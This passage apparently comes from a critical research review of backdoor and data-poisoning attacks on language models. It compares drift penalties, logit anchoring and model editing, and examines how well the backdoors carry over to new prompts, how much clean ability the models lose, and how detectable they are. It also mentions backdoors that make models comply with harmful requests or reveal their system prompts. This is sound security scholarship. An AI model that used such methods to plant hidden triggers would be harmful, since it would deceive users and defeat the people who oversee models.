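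This test doesn't show whether the penalty caused GPT-J's results, because all three models were fine-tuned with it. A 6-billion-weight model fine-tuned with plain cross-entropy might also have passed 90% on all twelve prompts, in which case size would explain the results. Only the ablation compares the losses.

### The most accurate prompt is often the most vulnerable

A user who wants to classify reviews will usually try several prompts and keep the one that is most accurate on clean examples. Kandpal and colleagues found that this helps the attacker. Across prompts, ASR rose with clean accuracy, and for each model the most accurate prompt also had nearly the highest ASR. An average over the twelve prompts therefore understates the risk to a user who chooses prompts this way.

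This link between accuracy and ASR is not mathematically necessary. If a prompt makes the model give the same answer to every input, accuracy is about 50%, while the ASR is either zero or 100%, depending on the answer. But calibration makes such one-sided answers rarer, and a model that guesses at random between two labels has an ASR near 50%. Part of the link may therefore arise because unusable prompts score near 50% on both measures and usable ones score higher on both.

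The link also applies only to different prompts for one task in one model. Among the twelve backdoored models in the main table, the correlation between clean accuracy and ASR is about 0.5, but it falls below 0.1 without the one model that did badly on both. A user therefore can't infer from a model's accuracy on a task how strong a backdoor in it would be.

### Four tasks and three sizes

The main table covers all four target tasks in three models, each fine-tuned with the drift penalty. The news articles (AG News) fall into four topics, the questions (TREC) into six types and the encyclopedia entries (DBPedia) into fourteen categories. Each cell below shows the pretrained model's figure before the arrow and the backdoored model's after it. Kandpal and colleagues report the second figure and the change, so the first is calculated from those.

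| Target task | Weights | ASR, % | Clean accuracy, % | German–English translation, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 1.3 billion | 31 → 48 | 80 → 89 | 17.7 → 11.9 |
| Sentiment | 2.7 billion | 4 → 99 | 66 → 84 | 24.2 → 21.7 |
| Sentiment | 6 billion | 3 → 100 | 92 → 91 | 28.5 → 11.8 |
| News topics | 1.3 billion | 34 → 62 | 65 → 79 | 17.7 → 14.6 |
| News topics | 2.7 billion | 40 → 90 | 47 → 60 | 24.2 → 19.1 |
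| News topics | 6 billion | 10 → 59 | 82 → 77 | 28.5 → 19.0 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 1.3 billion | 1 → 2 | 39 → 15 | 17.7 → 15.6 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 2.7 billion | 1 → 9 | 65 → 87 | 24.2 → 22.1 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 6 billion | 3 → 81 | 75 → 94 | 28.5 → 19.9 |
| Question types | 1.3 billion | 1 → 59 | 49 → 69 | 17.7 → 18.0 |
| Question types | 2.7 billion | 0 → 37 | 18 → 71 | 24.2 → 22.9 |
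| Question types | 6 billion | 2 → 100 | 54 → 86 | 28.5 → 20.6 |

The ASR rose in every row, but only four of the twelve backdoors reached 90%, and four stayed below 50%. The smallest sentiment model has an ASR of 48%, but the backdoor added only 17 points of that, because the original model already classified 31% of triggered positive reviews as negative.

The backdoor failed on encyclopedia categories in the two smaller models, with ASRs of 2% and 9%, though in different ways. In the 1.3-billion-weight model, clean accuracy also fell from 39% to 15%, compared with about 7% for random guessing among the fourteen categories. Although its fine-tuning had included correctly labelled entries, this model became worse at sorting entries under the held-out prompt, so neither the task nor the backdoor carried over to that prompt.

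The 2.7-billion-weight model did generalise the task to the held-out prompt, where its clean accuracy rose from 65% to 87%, but the backdoor worked on only 9% of triggered entries. This failure is the more instructive one because the model was trained with the drift penalty and handled the new prompt well. A model can evidently generalise much better from the clean examples than from the triggered ones in the same training run, and the penalty does not reliably prevent this.

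The attack success rate (ASR) rose with model size for sentiment and encyclopedia categories. For question types, the middle-sized model had the lowest ASR. For news topics, the ASR was 62% for the smallest model, 90% for the middle one, and 59% for the largest.

GPT-J's lower final score on the news task partly reflects its lower starting point. The 2.7-billion-weight model rose 50 points from 40%, and GPT-J rose 49 points from 10%, so the two backdoors added almost the same amount. But GPT-J had much more room to rise. If every input that the original model already put in the target class stayed there, the backdoor moved 83% of the remaining inputs in the 2.7-billion-weight model (50 of 60 points) and 54% in GPT-J (49 of 90). Larger size still did not help on news, and the claim that larger models have more robust backdoors rests mainly on the twelve sentiment prompts.

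Differences between the tasks are even harder to interpret, because the other three tasks have only one held-out prompt each, and some of these prompts differ more from their poisoning prompts than others do. For question types, the held-out prompt rewords the instruction but keeps the same label words in lower case, so "Location" becomes "location". For news, "World" becomes "international" and "Sports" becomes "athletics". In the encyclopedia task, half the labels change only in capitalization, while others change entirely, such as "Company" to "businesses". The paper doesn't say which class was the target in these three tasks, so it is unclear how much the word the backdoor had to produce changed.

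GPT-J's 100% on question types and 59% on news might reflect this difference in distance, but the order is reversed in the 2.7-billion-weight model, with 37% on question types and 90% on news. Each task has only one held-out prompt, so one awkward wording could account for any of these results.

### What the backdoored models lost

Translation got worse in eleven of the twelve models. The worst case is GPT-J with the sentiment backdoor, which kept only about 41% of its original score and translated worse than the unmodified model with 1.3 billion weights. An attacker who offers such a model as general-purpose risks detection, since anyone who tries it on German will see that something is wrong.

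Kandpal and colleagues are right that most of the backdoored models kept at least 75% of their original scores on the auxiliary tasks, but most of the exceptions come from GPT-J. The paper's table has 48 auxiliary results, four for each backdoored model. Nine of them are below 75% of the original score, and eight of those nine are from GPT-J. Each of the four GPT-J versions fell below 75% on at least one task, while the 2.7-billion-weight model never did.

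GPT-J, the model with the most dependable sentiment backdoor, also lost the most accuracy at classifying sentiment. One reason may be that it started further above chance. Its accuracy was 92% before any fine-tuning and fell to 60% when the backdoor targeted encyclopedia categories. In the same test, the 2.7-billion-weight model fell from 66% to 52%, a smaller loss, but it had started only 16 points above chance and ended almost at chance.

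Low starting scores can hide damage. The 2.7-billion-weight model sorted questions into six types with 18% accuracy, and random guessing would give about 17%, so its score on that auxiliary task had little room to fall. The score rose slightly after each of the other three backdoors, but this is weak evidence that fine-tuning preserved the model's abilities. Of the 48 auxiliary scores, 17 went up, many of them in this model.

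Sentiment accuracy is a better indicator because two of the three models started well above chance. It fell by 6 to 32 points in all nine cases where the backdoor targeted another task.

None of the twelve models fully meets all three of the attacker's criteria. The 2.7-billion-weight model with the sentiment backdoor comes closest, falling clearly short only on translation, where its score dropped by about a tenth.

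### What the comparison leaves out

Kandpal and colleagues introduced the penalty to protect the model's other abilities, but their ablation tested whether it helped the backdoor carry over to held-out prompts, and they reported only the ASR. The main table includes scores for the other abilities but has no row for a model trained without the penalty, so the paper doesn't show whether the penalty protected them. GPT-J might have lost even more of its translation score with plain cross-entropy, or about the same amount.

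Results from other work allow only a rough comparison. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) used ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-2 XL, with the whole text of poisoned SST2 reviews as the training target. The model's score on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, fell by 25% to 29%. The drop was nearly the same with 15 reviews as with 67,349, although the ASR rose from 74% to 99%. The translation scores of the penalised sentiment models in the table above fell by 33%, 11% and 59%. Two of these drops are larger than the one in *BadEdit* and one is smaller, but the model, test and loss function all differ, so the comparison can't show whether a penalty helps.

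The main table also lacks a model fine-tuned only on clean examples. Some of the damage to translation surely comes from training on film reviews, whether or not they contain a backdoor. Without that control, the table shows the total damage from the attacker's fine-tuning, but not how much comes from the backdoor rather than the task.

The most important gap in the ablation is the missing training detail. The paper's text omits the value of λ, the number of random seeds, the training lengths for the backdoors it compares, and the number of clean and triggered examples. Each of these could change how much the comparison means.

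Plain cross-entropy has no λ to tune, so if Kandpal and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that did best on held-out prompts, the penalised loss got several attempts and plain cross-entropy only one. They don't say whether they did this or how the result changes with λ. Because an unsquared penalty pulls with constant strength, the result could change quite suddenly as λ varies. The benefit would be much more convincing if it appeared across a wide range of values rather than only at one well-chosen value.

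Training length matters because stopping early also limits drift. A backdoor trained with plain cross-entropy might carry over well to unseen prompts after a short run but lose that ability as training continues. An ablation with one long run would then make the penalty look necessary, even though an attacker could get the same effect by stopping sooner. To rule this out, one could save the models trained with and without the penalty at several points and compare them where their weights have moved equally far from the pretrained ones. If the penalised backdoor still carried over better, the direction of the change would explain the benefit. If the difference vanished, distance alone would explain it, and any method that keeps the weights close might work as well.

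Random seeds and the choice of solved examples add noise that the comparison may not have averaged out. Two of the paper's tables suggest how large this noise can be. In the main table, the unmodified 2.7-billion-weight model has a clean accuracy of 66% on sentiment. In a separate table, on removing the backdoor by further fine-tuning, the same model scores 83%. That table doesn't name its task, but 83% matches none of the model's four starting scores in the main table. A different prompt or set of solved examples probably explains the gap. If such choices can shift an unmodified model's accuracy by 17 points or more, readers can't trust the size of a difference between two losses unless it comes from several runs and several sets of examples.

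The ablation also covers only one target task, two-class sentiment. The penalised backdoors in the two larger models worked best on this task, alongside question types in GPT-J. The paper does not show whether the penalty would have helped, hurt or made no difference on encyclopedia categories, where the penalised backdoors in the smaller models failed.

The reported result is still plausible, since Kandpal and colleagues saw what they considered a large difference on prompts that vary a good deal. But it is one comparison on one task, and it doesn't show whether the difference came from the penalty, a lucky value of λ or the length of training.

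### Newer models

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and the other three models from 2021. They were trained only to continue text, while most models now in use were also trained to follow instructions. No one appears to have published a repeat of the ablation on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether a drift penalty still makes a difference in them. Several newer studies test whether a backdoor carries over to unfamiliar inputs, but none varies the loss in this way.

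Hughes, Xing and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to plant backdoors in six models, ranging from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights to Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. The trigger made the models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. They trained the models on one collection of such requests and tested them on three others, and the backdoor worked on all three. They also mention that a trigger that made a model classify code as "safe" had the same effect on things other than code.

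This weakens the idea that a backdoor needs a drift penalty to spread. But the tests are easier than those of Kandpal and colleagues in one respect, because none of them changes the label words. Complying with a request doesn't depend on any particular word, and in the code example the answer is "safe" both times. These tests therefore don't cover the hard step in the sentiment experiments, which was from "Negative" to "bad" or 0.

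Hughes and colleagues also compared their backdoored models with a model fine-tuned on clean data, a control the 2023 experiments lacked. The backdoored models scored about the same on three general benchmarks, but their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed by −7.5 to +10 points. Much of the damage in the older models may therefore be avoidable without a penalty, although these benchmarks differ from the 2023 ones and none of them tests translation.

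They also found that in many of their backdoored models, tokens other than the trigger produced high attack success, so the models had become easy to manipulate in general. In the sentiment experiments, Kandpal and colleagues' clean accuracy rules out the possibility that the model calls most positive reviews negative even when nothing is added. GPT-J got 91% of untriggered reviews right, so even if all its errors were positive reviews that it called negative, it would have mislabeled only about 18% of the positive reviews on an evenly split test set. The ASR of 100% must therefore come from something added to the text. But Kandpal and colleagues report no test with an unrelated token in place of the trigger. That test would be worth adding, because some of the carry-over might be a general reaction to any odd word in a review.

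In other recent work, the backdoor affects free text, so there is no label function to vary. *ToxScreen* (2026) includes a backdoor that makes a model's answers negative in tone, and tests it on held-out instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction set. "Sentiment" here refers to the model's own writing, so the backdoor never has to produce a new word for the same class.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever deploys it. The poisoned data contained ten different system prompts, and the model revealed others that were not among them. This suggests that varying the poisoned data can also help a backdoor spread to new prompts, by making the model less likely to tie the behaviour to one prompt. The ablation compares losses on a single poisoning prompt, so it can't show whether a penalty would add any benefit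 once the data are varied.

Carry-over isn't automatic in some newer models either. In *BadLingual* (2025), where the trigger is the language of the input, a backdoor in chat models at first generalised poorly across tasks. The paper attributes this to differences in sentence style between tasks and improves generalisation with adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs altered to make the backdoor fail. Kandpal and colleagues tried to solve the same problem with a drift penalty.

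*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) uses SST2 again, with models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. Two of its attack methods, one based on cross-entropy, reached an ASR of 100% at all three model sizes immediately after the backdoors were planted. When methods tie at 100%, the ASR can't show any advantage of a drift penalty. Repeating the ablation on such models would require held-out prompts difficult enough for some of the backdoors to fail.

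## Comparisons of penalised and unpenalised poisoning by other groups

Several other groups have each planted a backdoor with and without a limit on drift and compared the results. Unlike Kandpal and colleagues, none of them tested both versions on prompts with new label words. Many of their comparisons use classifiers whose inputs always have the same form, so they don't test whether the backdoor works on new forms of input. But these experiments can show how much of the model's normal behaviour a penalty protects and whether it strengthens or weakens the backdoor.

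### What a tight limit costs

Garg and colleagues varied the limit on how far each weight could move, so their results directly show what an attacker loses by staying close to the original model. They backdoored two small text classifiers (one convolutional, one recurrent) on three two-class tasks, and three image classifiers on CIFAR-10. The table shows results for the convolutional network on film reviews, with each limit given as a multiple of the tightest one.

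| Limit on each weight's change | Clean accuracy, % | Triggered reviews classed as positive, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.96 | – |
| Tightest | 79.60 | 52.05 |
| 5 times as wide | 72.76 | 72.08 |
| 10 times as wide | 75.77 | 92.48 |
| 100 times as wide | 78.87 | 100 |
| No limit | 79.76 | 100 |

The target class was "positive", and the last column includes reviews that were already positive, so a figure near 50% means there is hardly any backdoor. To convert the 72% to an ASR, suppose that half the reviews are positive and the model gets all of those right. They account for 50 of the 72 points, and the other 22 come from the negative half, so the ASR is 44%. If the model got some of the positive reviews wrong, the ASR would be higher.

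With the tightest limit, the model kept its accuracy but the backdoor barely worked. At five times that limit, the backdoor worked on about half the negative reviews, and accuracy on clean reviews had dropped by seven points. Both figures then improved as the limit was loosened, and the best result came with no limit. Garg and colleagues suggest that when the weights can change only a little, training finds values that help the backdoor but hurt accuracy on clean reviews, whereas with more freedom it can find values that are good for both.

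On the other two text tasks, the convolutional network with no limit was more accurate than the original (90.0% against 88.0%, and 89.6% against 88.2%). Garg and colleagues think the extra training examples of the target class may have helped. Under the tightest limit, accuracy on these tasks fell by three to four points, and the backdoor still hardly worked.

The image classifiers followed the same pattern. Under its tightest limit, the smallest lost 4.7 points of clean accuracy and assigned only 18% of triggered images to the target class (chance is 10%). With no limit, it lost 1.3 points and the backdoor worked almost every time.

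Under tight limits on how far each weight could move, backdoors worked better in deeper image networks. With the same limit, a 20-layer network classified 18% of triggered images as the target class, compared with 37% for 32 layers and 75% for 56. One likely reason is that a deeper network has more weights, so the same limit on each one allows a larger total change. The weights moved by 1.8% of the length of the original weight vector in the smallest network and 2.9% in the largest. A penalty on Euclidean distance, like the one in Kandpal and colleagues' loss, applies to the total change, so it wouldn't let larger models move further in this way.

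These were hard limits, but Zhang, Lyu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off with penalties. On CIFAR-10, raising the strength of either the L2 penalty or logit anchoring kept the model's behaviour closer to the original, but too strong a penalty weakened the backdoor.

### Four penalties on the same tasks

The broadest comparison also comes from Zhang, Lyu and colleagues. They started from accurate classifiers and assumed that the attacker had only 64 sentences or 640 images. The text classifier was BERT, a pretrained language model that they had already fine-tuned to sort reviews into two fixed classes. The IMDB dataset contains whole film reviews rather than single sentences like those in SST-2.

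Each cell gives the ASR first and clean accuracy second, both in percent.

| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – / 92.32 | – / 93.59 | – / 94.72 |
| Plain cross-entropy | 99.77 / 87.61 | 99.96 / 78.91 | 97.63 / 93.58 |
| L2 penalty | 99.08 / 88.30 | 99.26 / 80.25 | 93.48 / 93.68 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.88 / 87.27 | 99.80 / 82.98 | 95.20 / 93.81 |
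| Neural network surgery | 98.51 / 88.07 | 99.82 / 83.64 | 97.67 / 93.89 |
| Logit anchoring | 99.66 / 88.53 | 99.88 / 84.85 | 97.28 / 94.41 |

No penalty in this table raised the ASR by more than about a tenth of a point. Anchoring lowered it slightly on all three datasets and on the two harder image datasets in the study. The L2 penalty did worst on CIFAR-10, where it cut the ASR from 97.63% to 93.48% and raised clean accuracy by only a tenth of a point. On text, plain cross-entropy already achieved an ASR close to 100%, so a penalty could improve it very little.

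The methods differ most in clean accuracy on IMDB. Plain poisoning lowered it by 14.7 points. The L2 penalty reduced that drop to 13.3 points, surgery to about 10, and anchoring to 8.7. The L2 penalty, which is the closest of these to the one Kandpal and colleagues used, prevented less than a tenth of the drop.

The L2 penalty's 1.3-point advantage in clean accuracy on IMDB may be noise. In a separate test, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues ran plain poisoning and anchoring five times each, with different examples each time, but they didn't repeat the L2 runs. Plain poisoning averaged 79.7% clean accuracy on IMDB, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, which is larger than the L2 penalty's advantage.

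The benefit of anchoring held up much better across repeated runs. Anchoring averaged 89.4% clean accuracy on IMDB, almost ten points above plain poisoning, and 87.2% on SST-2, compared with 83.3% for plain poisoning. The single runs in the table therefore understate how much anchoring improves clean accuracy on text. On CIFAR-10 the average gain was only 0.6 points, though that was still large compared with the variation between runs.

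Zhang, Lyu and colleagues gave the penalised methods an advantage by searching over 19 penalty strengths for text and 22 for images. Across their five datasets, the strength they chose varied 50-fold for the L2 penalty and 250-fold for anchoring. An attacker who copied a strength from one task to another might therefore gain much less from a penalty than the results in the table. However, they reported every method at its best point in training, so plain poisoning had the benefit of early stopping.

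This search makes the L2 result on CIFAR-10 a little puzzling. The weakest penalties searched should behave almost like plain poisoning, yet the sum of ASR and clean accuracy is four points lower for the reported L2 model than for plain poisoning. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues recommend choosing the strength with the highest sum, but they can't have followed only that rule here, unless the runs were unusually noisy. They may have accepted a weaker backdoor to keep the outputs closer to the original model's.

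The penalties also compare differently when measured by how much individual answers change. On IMDB, anchoring, which penalises changes in the logits, changed them least. But surgery kept the output probabilities closer to the original model's, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.53, against 0.70 for anchoring and 1.01 for plain poisoning. Both had a lower divergence than the L2 penalty, but which method is best depends partly on the measure.

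### There was little drift to prevent

The L2 penalty may have helped so little partly because plain fine-tuning already stayed close to the clean model. With 640 images, plain poisoning moved the CIFAR-10 classifier's weights by 1.51 units. The L2 penalty reduced this to 0.88, and anchoring reduced it to 1.33. All three distances are tiny compared with the 44 units that a random start produced.

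Zhang, Lyu and colleagues also trained from random weights, where there is a lot of drift for an L2 penalty to prevent. With a penalty on distance from the clean model, the result ended 1.45 units away from it instead of 44, and the average squared logit change fell from 1.43 to 0.93. But the attack success rate also fell, from 99.6% to 97.9%, and clean accuracy was slightly lower than without the penalty.

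Having more data also helped more than the L2 penalty did. When the attacker had the full CIFAR-10 training set and started from the clean model, poisoning without the penalty reached 99.35% ASR and 94.79% clean accuracy, slightly above the clean model's 94.72%. Adding the L2 penalty lowered these figures to 98.21% and 94.22%. Much of the damage in the table above therefore comes from training on so few examples, and an attacker with enough clean data may not need a penalty to avoid it.

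In one variant, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues used knowledge distillation, training the backdoored model to match the outputs of a different clean network. The weights moved 1.95 units, farther than with plain poisoning, yet clean accuracy was 94.52%, slightly better than with anchoring. Copying good answers on clean images seems to have mattered more for clean accuracy than staying near the original weights.

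These results are all about preserving a classifier, and they are less encouraging for weight penalties than for output penalties. They don't contradict Kandpal and colleagues' claim about held-out prompts, because the test inputs had the same form as the training inputs. A penalty could still change the attack success rate in a new format even if it had no effect on it in the training format.

### Fifteen examples in a prompted model

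Li and colleagues come closer to that question in *BadEdit*, because their models answer through prompts. They used plain fine-tuning and logit anchoring as baselines for their own method, editing. Editing calculates a change to a few inner layers that makes the trigger lead to the target answer while disturbing those layers' outputs on general text as little as possible.

Their main experiments used 15 clean examples and triggered copies of them for each method. They then tested the models zero-shot and few-shot, with the same format and label words. The few-shot prompts contained two or four solved examples (the paper gives both numbers). This tests whether a backdoor carries over to a prompt with more context, which is easier than carrying over to a new format or answer word.

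The results for SST-2 sentiment, where the target class was "Negative", were as follows.

| Model | Training | ASR zero-shot, % | ASR few-shot, % | Clean accuracy zero-shot, % | Clean accuracy few-shot, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None (original) | 0.00 | 0.46 | 57.80 | 86.12 |
| GPT-2 XL | Plain fine-tuning | 73.65 | 75.23 | 50.92 | 52.64 |
| GPT-2 XL | Logit anchoring | 54.68 | 78.06 | 54.46 | 82.50 |
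| GPT-J | None (original) | 0.00 | 0.27 | 64.22 | 92.66 |
| GPT-J | Plain fine-tuning | 95.02 | 0.00 | 59.63 | 49.08 |
| GPT-J | Logit anchoring | 90.13 | 93.46 | 60.39 | 73.05 |

Anchoring the backdoor with a drift penalty improved few-shot attack success much more on GPT-J than on GPT-2 XL. On GPT-J, the backdoor from plain fine-tuning worked on 95% of triggered reviews zero-shot but on none few-shot, while the anchored backdoor worked on more than 90% in both cases. On GPT-2 XL, the plain backdoor did slightly better few-shot than zero-shot, and anchoring raised the few-shot attack success rate by only three points.

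The plain baseline also used the language modelling loss, rather than the plain cross-entropy used in Kandpal and colleagues' comparison. Li and colleagues describe in some detail how they trained this baseline but don't give the penalty strength for anchoring, so it's hard to say how well they tuned it.

### Checking the drop to zero

The few-shot result for GPT-J needs a closer look because clean accuracy also fell to 49.08%, about what a model would score by giving every review the same answer. If GPT-J did this, its ASR would only reflect which answer it gave.

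The class counts in the test data allow a more exact check. Li and colleagues used the SST-2 validation set, which has 872 sentences according to Hugging Face's *Stanford Sentiment Treebank v2*. Potts's *Supervised sentiment analysis* lists 428 negative and 444 positive sentences for the two-class version. A model that always answers "Negative" therefore has a clean accuracy of 428/872 = 49.08%, and one that always answers "Positive" has 444/872 = 50.92%.

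| Behaviour on every input | Clean accuracy, % | ASR for the target class "Negative", % |
|---|---|---|
| Always "Negative" | 49.08 | 100 |
| Always "Positive" | 50.92 | 0 |
| Reported for GPT-J, plain, few-shot | 49.08 | 0.00 |

GPT-J's clean accuracy matches, to the second decimal, that of a model that always answers "Negative", but its ASR matches that of one that always answers "Positive", so no single fixed answer can produce both numbers. The model might have answered "Negative" to clean reviews and something else to triggered ones, which would be a backdoor working in reverse. It might have produced words other than the two labels on triggered reviews, if the scoring allowed that. It might also have got exactly 428 reviews right with some other mix of answers, or one of the two figures could be a mistake. The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

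Other results in the same tables do fit a model that gives the same answer to every clean input. Li and colleagues included a baseline that fine-tunes only the first few layers. GPT-J trained this way had a few-shot clean accuracy of 50.92% and an ASR of 0.00%, exactly the figures for a model that always answers "Positive". Plain fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL also gave a zero-shot clean accuracy of 50.92%, but the trigger still changed the answer to "Negative" in 74% of cases.

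The training data probably explain this. According to the paper's appendix, the baselines used the same small dataset as the editing method, in which the clean SST-2 examples were all positive and the triggered copies were all labelled "Negative". A model can fit such data perfectly by answering "Positive" unless the trigger is present, regardless of what the review says. Plain fine-tuning does not penalise this shortcut, whereas anchoring keeps the model's scores close to those of the original model, which depend on the review's content.

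Under plain fine-tuning, GPT-J no longer worked as a sentiment classifier with few-shot prompts, so its ASR of zero isn't good evidence that a backdoor in a working model failed to carry over. The experiment does suggest that anchoring preserved more of the classifier's accuracy. In GPT-2 XL, few-shot clean accuracy was 82.5% with anchoring and 52.6% without it, a gap that would matter much more to an attacker than the three-point difference in ASR. In GPT-J, the anchored model's accuracy was still almost 20 points below the original's 92.66%, a drop that an attentive user would notice.

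### News topics and free text

Anchoring raised the attack success rate more when the target task was classifying news by topic. In GPT-2 XL, the plain backdoor worked on 31% of triggered articles zero-shot and 26% few-shot, compared with 85% and 84% for the anchored one. In GPT-J, the plain backdoor never worked, while the anchored one reached 87% zero-shot and 69% few-shot.

The plain backdoor was already weak or absent zero-shot, so its problem here wasn't carrying over to longer prompts. Fifteen examples were apparently too few for plain fine-tuning to plant it properly. When Li and colleagues used the full training set, both methods reached an ASR of at least 99% on sentiment and news in both models. Anchoring can therefore make up for a lack of data, but when data are plentiful, plain fine-tuning's ASR leaves almost no room for improvement.

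Anchoring also didn't guarantee that a backdoor would keep working in a longer prompt. GPT-J's anchored news backdoor lost 18 points when the prompt contained solved examples, even though clean accuracy rose from 42% to 76%. This fits a suggestion by Li and colleagues that solved examples can push a backdoored model back towards correct answers.

Two further tasks had no fixed list of classes. In one, the trigger made the model name the same wrong language whenever a prompt asked for a person's mother tongue. Anchoring raised the zero-shot ASR from 67% to 92% in GPT-2 XL and from 42% to 88% in GPT-J. It also reduced the damage to the model's answers when the trigger was absent. The original GPT-J gave the true answer a higher probability than the attacker's answer for 99% of the facts. This share fell to 14% with plain fine-tuning and 53% with anchoring.

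In the other task, the trigger made the model give a negative opinion about whatever topic the user raised. Plain fine-tuning achieved ASRs of 98% in GPT-2 XL and 95% in GPT-J, and anchoring achieved 89% and 96%. But both methods also greatly changed the models' answers to untriggered questions. On a similarity scale where 100 means the same words as before, those answers scored below 1 with plain fine-tuning and only 19 and 12 with anchoring. The edited models scored 98 and 96, so the backdoor could be planted without such extensive changes.

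### Damage to unrelated tasks

Li and colleagues also tested the sentiment-backdoored models on two unrelated tasks, CoQA and ZsRE. CoQA tests question answering, and ZsRE tests whether a model can supply facts about named people and things. For CoQA, the table gives the share of answers that exactly match the reference, then F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| Model | Data | Training | ZsRE, % | CoQA exact match, % | CoQA F1 |
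|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | – | None (original) | 34.10 | 44.50 | 55.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | 15 examples | Plain | 28.82 | 33.40 | 48.31 |
| GPT-2 XL | 15 examples | Anchoring | 30.37 | 34.63 | 44.81 |
| GPT-2 XL | Full set | Plain | 27.97 | 31.60 | 43.17 |
| GPT-2 XL | Full set | Anchoring | 28.86 | 33.40 | 47.93 |
| GPT-J | – | None (original) | 38.88 | 55.60 | 68.79 |
| GPT-J | 15 examples | Plain | 24.84 | 37.50 | 52.69 |
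| GPT-J | 15 examples | Anchoring | 25.16 | 36.73 | 46.45 |
| GPT-J | Full set | Plain | 31.37 | 40.20 | 53.67 |
| GPT-J | Full set | Anchoring | 27.07 | 44.10 | 59.67 |

With 15 examples, anchoring barely helped. GPT-J's exact-match score on CoQA was slightly lower with anchoring than without it, and F1 was lower in both models. With the full dataset, anchoring helped somewhat on CoQA, raising GPT-J's exact-match score from 40.2% to 44.1% and recovering about a quarter of the drop from the original model's score. But it made GPT-J more than four points worse on ZsRE.

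Anchoring scored better than plain fine-tuning in eight of the twelve comparisons, but it never recovered more than about two-fifths of what plain fine-tuning had lost. One would expect roughly this from an output penalty computed only on film reviews during training.

Training only the first few layers didn't give consistent protection either. With 15 examples, this baseline scored 39.1% on CoQA in GPT-2 XL, better than plain fine-tuning or anchoring, but only 35.7% in GPT-J, worse than both. Leaving most of the weights unchanged evidently doesn't ensure that the model keeps its abilities.

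The edited models' exact-match scores barely fell, to 44.3% and 55.5%, possibly because editing is designed to preserve the layers' outputs on general text, not only on film reviews. This would support the idea that an output penalty preserves performance better when the attacker computes it on more varied text. But editing also changes only 2% to 3% of the weights and doesn't use ordinary fine-tuning, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

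Li and colleagues didn't test an L2 penalty or any other penalty on distance from the pretrained weights, so their results can't show whether Kandpal and colleagues' penalty would have protected other abilities better than anchoring did.

### New formats are easier than new label words

Most of Kandpal and colleagues' held-out prompts changed the prompt format and the label words at once, whereas Li and colleagues changed them separately in an appendix. In the new format, they asked for the topic or sentiment in a sentence instead of after a heading. In the label-word test, they changed only the word for the target class, from "Negative" to "Bad" for reviews and from "Sports" to "Athlete" for news.

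This test covered only the edited models, all of which started with an ASR of at least 99.95% on these tasks. Each cell shows the ASR after the change, zero-shot first and few-shot second.

| Model and task | New format, % | New label word, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, sentiment | 93 / 97 | 61 / 72 |
| GPT-J, sentiment | 92 / 100 | 58 / 79 |
| GPT-2 XL, news | 99 / 100 | 96 / 93 |
| GPT-J, news | 82 / 100 | 73 / 93 |

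The average drop was under 5 points for a new format, including the two free-text tasks, and around 20 points for a new label word. The drop for a new label word differed greatly between tasks, averaging 32 points when "Negative" was changed to "Bad" and 11 when "Sports" was changed to "Athlete". On sentiment, changing the answer word clearly weakened the backdoor more than changing the sentence around the review.

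Solved examples in the prompt made the backdoor more robust to a change of label word. On sentiment, the change lowered the ASR by about 40 points zero-shot but only 24 few-shot. The examples show the model that "Bad" is now the word for a negative review, so a backdoor that pushes towards the negative class is more likely to produce that word. Kandpal and colleagues' results are all few-shot and might have looked worse without solved examples.

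Some of the drop may have little to do with the backdoor, because "Bad" could be a less likely word than "Positive" after the heading "Sentiment:", whatever the review says. Contextual calibration would correct for this at least partly, but Li and colleagues don't mention using it. They also call the drop from new formats statistically insignificant without reporting a test.

The models trained with plain fine-tuning and with logit anchoring were not given this test. Testing them would have been a natural way to check Kandpal and colleagues' claim independently, because the models, the task and the changed prompts were already available. The appendix therefore shows which kind of change weakens an edited backdoor most, but not whether a drift penalty would reduce the damage.

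### Carrying over without a drift penalty

In *NOTABLE*, Mei, Li and colleagues (2023) used no drift penalty to build a backdoor meant to work with whatever prompt the user chooses. Their loss is the sum of the prediction errors on clean and triggered texts. They changed the poisoned data instead, tying the trigger to about 30 words with a similar meaning rather than to a single label word.

Their models were BERT and two relatives, which fill in a blank in a sentence. In this scenario, users download the backdoored model and retrain it on clean data for their own task, with their own prompts. After that retraining, the ASR was above 90% on six tasks in both BERT and the smaller DistilBERT, and clean accuracy stayed within two points of that of a model without the backdoor. One of the six tasks was to judge whether one text follows from another. The ASR on that task was already about 50%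 with no backdoor, which makes the result less impressive.

In the most relevant test, Mei and colleagues varied how users obtain their prompts, comparing prompts written by hand with prompts that a program found by searching for useful words. They included BToP, an earlier attack that ties the trigger to the model's internal representation of the blank. The table gives the ASR on BERT for both attacks.

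| Task | BToP, handwritten, % | BToP, searched, % | NOTABLE, handwritten, % | NOTABLE, searched, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 98.5 | 86.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 80.1 | 15.3 | 91.3 | 92.3 |
| Toxic tweets | 93.5 | 76.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

BToP lost between 12 and 65 points when the prompts changed, while NOTABLE lost almost none. NOTABLE also worked with continuous prompts, which consist of trained vectors instead of words. In the larger RoBERTa model, its ASR with such prompts was 99.5% on film reviews, 88.0% on yes/no questions and 99.9% on tweets.

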